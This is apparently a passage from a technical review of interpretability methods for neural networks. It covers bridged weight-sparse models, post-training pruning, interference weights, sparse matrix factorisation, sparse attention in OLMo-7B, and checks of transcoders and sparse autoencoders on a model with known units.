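Researchers can train two models to correspond instead of assuming that they do. Gao and colleagues start with a trained dense model and train a weight-sparse model alongside it. Before each attention and MLP layer, they add a bridge made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder $f_i$ converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's by multiplying it by a weight matrix and keeping only the largest values. The decoder $g_i$ converts back using only a weight matrix.

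The sparse model still learns to predict the next token, and further terms in the loss tie it to the dense model. One term penalises errors in the conversions. Two others start a prediction in one model and finish it in the other:

$$\mathcal L_{d\to s}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,S_i(f_i(h^d_i))\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{s\to d}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,D_i(g_i(h^s_i))\big)$$

Here $h^d_i$ and $h^s_i$ are the dense and sparse models' streams at point $i$, $y^d$ is the dense model's prediction, and $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the rest of the sparse and dense models from that point on. $\mathcal L_{d\to s}$ is low if the sparse model can take over partway through and still reach the dense model's prediction, and $\mathcal L_{s\to d}$ is low if the dense model can take over from the sparse one.

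Ideally, any mixture of parts from the two models would work. A four-layer transformer has eight attention and MLP parts, so there are $2^8=256$ mixtures. Training covers only the mixtures that switch between models once. There are fewer than 20 of these, and Gao and colleagues treat them as an approximation to the full set.

The bridge lets a researcher find a readable node in the sparse model and change the matching direction in the dense one. Suppose a sparse channel is 2 at a double quotation mark and −2 at a single one, and the decoder's weights for this channel begin 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1. Making a double mark look like a single one means changing the channel by −4, so the researcher adds −2, 1.2 and −0.4 to the first three numbers of the dense stream. A steering strength between 0 and 1 scales the change.

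Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model, using a separate sparse model for each of two tasks. In the first test, they steered the quotation channel on a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and the dense model's probability of closing it with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they steered a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which end in a colon. Steering a `return True` line towards `while True` made the dense model more likely to write a colon instead of starting a new line, though the effect was weaker.

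These tests show that the dense model uses information that the sparse model's nodes identify. It may still reach the answer through different steps, since a simple difference between average activations was also enough to steer Topo-Omni towards faces. The researchers chose the nodes by hand, and only in a very small model.

A bridged sparse model also has to reproduce the dense model's computation, so the compute penalty still applies. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing it by explaining only part of the dense model, with a bridged sparse model trained on a narrow set of texts that involve, say, deception or refusal. Researchers would first need texts that bring out the behaviour, and the sparse model might miss other mechanisms that produce it in other texts.

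### Deleting weights from a finished model

Deleting weights after training is the least compute-intensive way to get a sparse version of a large model. Zhang tested whether this simplifies DeiT-III, an image transformer trained to recognise 1,000 classes. The main method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input activation and deletes the weights with the smallest products. With 70% of its weights deleted and some finetuning, the network came within a few percentage points of its original accuracy. With 90% deleted, it stayed about 20 points below the original.

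Pruning made the weights more modular. The normalised cut of the original network was 0.27 below that of copies with shuffled weights, and this gap grew to 0.54 with 70% of the weights pruned and 1.03 with 90% pruned. Much of the growth comes from the positions of the deleted weights, because the gap at 70% was 0.33 when Zhang left the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights.

The circuits were slightly larger in the pruned networks, however. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduces the network's decisions about whether an image belongs to the class. In the dense network, the circuits contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes on average, or about 11,100. In the pruned networks, that share was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher, or roughly 420 to 620 more nodes.

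Differences this small could easily come from the search or the finetuning, so the study's controls are important. A dense copy that received the same finetuning without pruning needed 0.24 points more nodes than the original, and the network pruned to 70% needed another 0.58 points. Finetuning therefore explains less than a third of the increase. The search used each network's own decisions as the target and limited how much normalisation could amplify a few surviving nodes. Without that limit, the pruned networks' circuits look smaller than they should.

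Zhang also compared circuits that reproduce their networks equally well, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the circuit and the network agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose a heavily pruned network recognises a class in only 20 of 100 test images. A circuit that always outputs "no" agrees with it 80% of the time, but chance agreement is also 80%, so $\kappa$ is 0. A circuit that outputs "yes" on 15 of the 20 and "no" on everything else agrees 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 71%, so $\kappa$ is about 0.83. For each class, Zhang found the lowest $\kappa$ among the networks and trimmed every circuit to that level. For the American alligator, this reduced the dense network's circuit from 16.7% of nodes to 15.8%.

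Zhang ran another control to check that the circuits matter to their classes. Deleting 70% of the weights without finetuning badly hurt some classes. Restoring weights inside a class's own dense circuit undid most of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number elsewhere undid much less. The circuits therefore contain much of what each class depends on, so the lack of shrinkage is unlikely to reflect a search that returned arbitrary nodes.

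None of the alternative settings made the circuits clearly smaller, and they grew more, by 2.12 points, when Zhang deleted the smallest weights. The growth is less certain than the lack of shrinkage, because in a check on 20 classes that replaced deleted nodes with their activations on other images, one of the 90% networks no longer differed from the dense one.

These results are compatible with those for weight-sparse language models. A network that keeps 10% of its weights is 100 times denser than one that keeps 1 in 1,000, and pruning starts from a network whose units already mix features. The 16-fold reduction in weight-sparse models was also measured in edges, and Zhang's circuits shrank by that kind of measure too.

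### Deleting interference between readable features

A weight between two polysemantic units can serve several features at once, so researchers might do better to rewrite the model in terms of features before deleting any weights. Researchers at Anthropic tried this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a long list of sparse features. They then computed about 331 million virtual weights, which give the direct effect of each token or feature on every other one. That is more than 100 times the number of original parameters.

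Some virtual weights are interference weights, which arise because so many connections share a residual stream of 256 numbers. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to a next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The researchers measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions. For a sample of the weights, they also tested whether removing each one raises the loss.

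Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is about 50 million, so a person would still have to read 17 times as many weights as the original model had. Nearly half of the sampled weights (47.6%) lowered the loss on average, so a better way to choose which weights to remove would probably not help much.

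The researchers conclude that they need a better set of features, in which far fewer connections matter. This indirectly supports imposing sparsity during training, when a model can still change its features to suit the constraint. Their measures also don't scale well to leading models, because checking whether every weight helps took too much computation even in a one-layer model.

### Splitting each matrix into sparse factors

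Another option is to look for better units in the weights themselves. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones, $A$ and $B$. Suppose four inputs each feed four outputs with a weight of 1, which takes 16 connections. A single unit in between, which adds up the inputs and passes the sum to every output, does the same job with 8. Real matrices don't split this neatly, so the method allows some error and minimises it on activations $h$ that occur in practice:

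$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad \lVert A\rVert_0+\lVert B\rVert_0\le K$$

Here $K$ is the number of nonzero weights allowed. The algorithm improves $A$ with $B$ fixed, then $B$ with $A$ fixed, and repeats. A search for circuits can then include each unit between $A$ and $B$.

Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in each of several models, the largest being Qwen3.5-27B. Their method reached the same loss as a transcoder with less than 1% of the data, and its circuits had fewer connections. The result is smaller than the model's size suggests, because every other matrix stayed dense. Comparing circuits by their number of connections also favours a method that makes connections sparse.

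The harder test was to replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once. Yan and colleagues compared the result with a model that had sparse weights throughout its training, as in Gao and colleagues' method, and about the same number of nonzero weights (26.8 million):

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, then finetuning | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
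| Sparse weights throughout training | 2,884 million tokens | 3.45 |

The small errors in each matrix add up, which is why the first loss is so high. Finetuning the nonzero weights repairs the damage, but the researcher then explains an altered copy of the model. The comparison also covers only mild sparsity, with about a third of the weights nonzero, versus 1 in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also switched off the limit on activations. So the factors match weight-sparse training only at a level of sparsity where that training has shown little of its benefit.

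This experiment also bears on whether sparse and dense models share circuits. Switching off the circuit found in the sparsely trained model barely hurt performance, or even improved it, on two of four tasks: completing a Python description and working out which person in a sentence received something. In the factorised GPT-2, switching off the circuit hurt performance on all four tasks. The two models have nearly the same loss, so either they perform these two tasks differently or the circuit search failed in one of the models.

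There is less evidence that the new units have readable meanings. Yan and colleagues examined six units from a circuit that compares numbers and linked four of them to numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning.

### Sparse attention in a model with 7 billion parameters

The clearest recent example of a model with more than a billion parameters that researchers have trained for interpretability is a version of OLMo-7B, an open language model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made its attention sparse and left its MLP layers dense. In ordinary attention the softmax gives every earlier token at least a little weight, so a person can't rule any of them out. Draye and colleagues add a gate that can be exactly zero:

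$$A_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the usual attention weight, $v_j$ is the value at token $j$, and the gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 (open) with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise. The gate is open about 95% of the time when $q_i\cdot k_j$ is 3, and less than 1% of the time when it is −5.

Draye and colleagues then finetune the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss near a target $\tau$:

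$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_\theta\ \Big[\sum_l\mathbb{E}\,|A_l|+\lambda\,(\text{loss}-\tau)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and the sum counts the open gates in each layer $l$. $\lambda$ falls when the model predicts better than the target, which increases the pressure to close gates, and rises when it predicts worse, which shifts the emphasis of training back to prediction. The researchers therefore choose the acceptable loss in advance, and training determines how sparse the model can be. With a fixed penalty, such as the one on connection length, they would accept whatever loss resulted.

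Finetuning left OLMo-7B using 0.44% of its attention connections and raised its loss from 2.25 to about 2.29. The finetuned model gives the correct next token about 4% less probability on average, which is close to the paper's claim of unchanged performance. A version of GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. With 64 tokens of text, each head has 2,080 possible connections if a token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so 0.22% is about five. For OLMo-7B, finetuning a small set of added weights was enough, which takes far less compute than training a weight-sparse model. But the sequences were only 512 tokens long, so it is unclear whether attention stays this sparse over a long document.

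The sparser models also had smaller circuits. Draye and colleagues ranked the attention heads by their effect on an answer and counted how many were needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for it. To copy the last letter of a repeated sequence, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the finetuning and 9 after. Across four other tasks on the two models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Counting heads is fairer, since counting connections favours sparse models. Draye and colleagues compared the sparse models with the originals, so a dense copy finetuned without the penalty, like Zhang's, would show how much of the reduction comes from sparsity.

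Sparse attention shows which earlier tokens the model attends to, but not what information it takes from them. The MLP units are still polysemantic, so researchers need another method to interpret them.

### Checking the tools on a model with known units

For large models, that other method is usually a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. It is hard to tell whether the features these methods find are the ones the model uses, since nobody knows what those are. Korznikov and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Sparse Transformer, in which each MLP layer's output is a sum of at most 8 vectors, one for each active unit, from a known set of 8,192.

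They trained both tools on the middle layer, with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time to match the real layer. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the layer's output from that same output, and the transcoder learns to predict it from the layer's input. For each true vector $u_i$, they found the most similar learned vector $r_j$ and averaged the similarities:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(u_i,r_j)$$

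The transcoder scored 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465, even though the autoencoder seems to have the easier task because it receives the outputs it has to rebuild. The true vectors would be a perfect solution for the autoencoder, but many other sets of vectors can rebuild the outputs nearly as well. The transcoder also has to learn when each unit becomes active, which probably rules out many of the wrong sets. It kept its lead when the researchers allowed 4 or 16 active features and when they changed the sparsity rule, with three random seeds for each version.

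Neither score is high. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees between a true vector and its closest match, and 0.465 to about 62 degrees. Random directions would score roughly 0.24. Korznikov and colleagues also made the test easier by giving both tools the correct number of features, which nobody knows for a production model. A dense model may not even have a definite list of sparse units to recover. The result therefore supports preferring transcoders more strongly than it supports trusting what they find.

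### Leaving training alone

Post hoc tools already work to some extent on large models, and no constrained model has come close to matching them there. Barez and colleagues date the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. Anthropic's researchers have since built attribution graphs for production models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. To build a graph for a prompt, they replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers. They then map which active features directly influence which others on the way to the predicted word. Gao and colleagues, who favour a different approach, acknowledge that these graphs yield circuits for a variety of behaviours.

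Each graph explains only one prompt, because the virtual weights that would describe the model in general are full of interference. The method also does not fully explain attention. Later work by Anthropic traces which features make a head attend where it does, but one feature often influences another through many heads at once, so the result is rarely a simple circuit. The explanations also depend on a transcoder that only approximates the model and can leave out intermediate steps, as the toy experiment on cross-layer transcoders showed.

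Draye and colleagues also found that training a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo-7B would take too much computation, and the largest open one they knew of was for a model with about 2 billion parameters. Earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoder features could have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, far too many to read.

Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights rather than its activations into simple parts, is at an earlier stage. Yan and colleagues tried one such method, VPD, on a single matrix of GPT-2 Small. VPD's loss stopped improving before it reached the level of the other methods, and they had to change its objective before they could compare circuits. VPD's developers might well get better results, since Yan and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method.

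The two approaches can also help each other, since sparse attention addresses one of the main faults of attribution graphs. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 before and after making its attention sparse. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads carried most of the influence that the "large" features had on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Over ten graphs, a typical link between features depended on 3.4 times fewer heads, and tracing the links in one graph took several minutes instead of several hours. They could not repeat this on OLMo-7B because they had no transcoder for it. Anthropic has already built cross-layer transcoders for production models, so a large company could probably run that test now.
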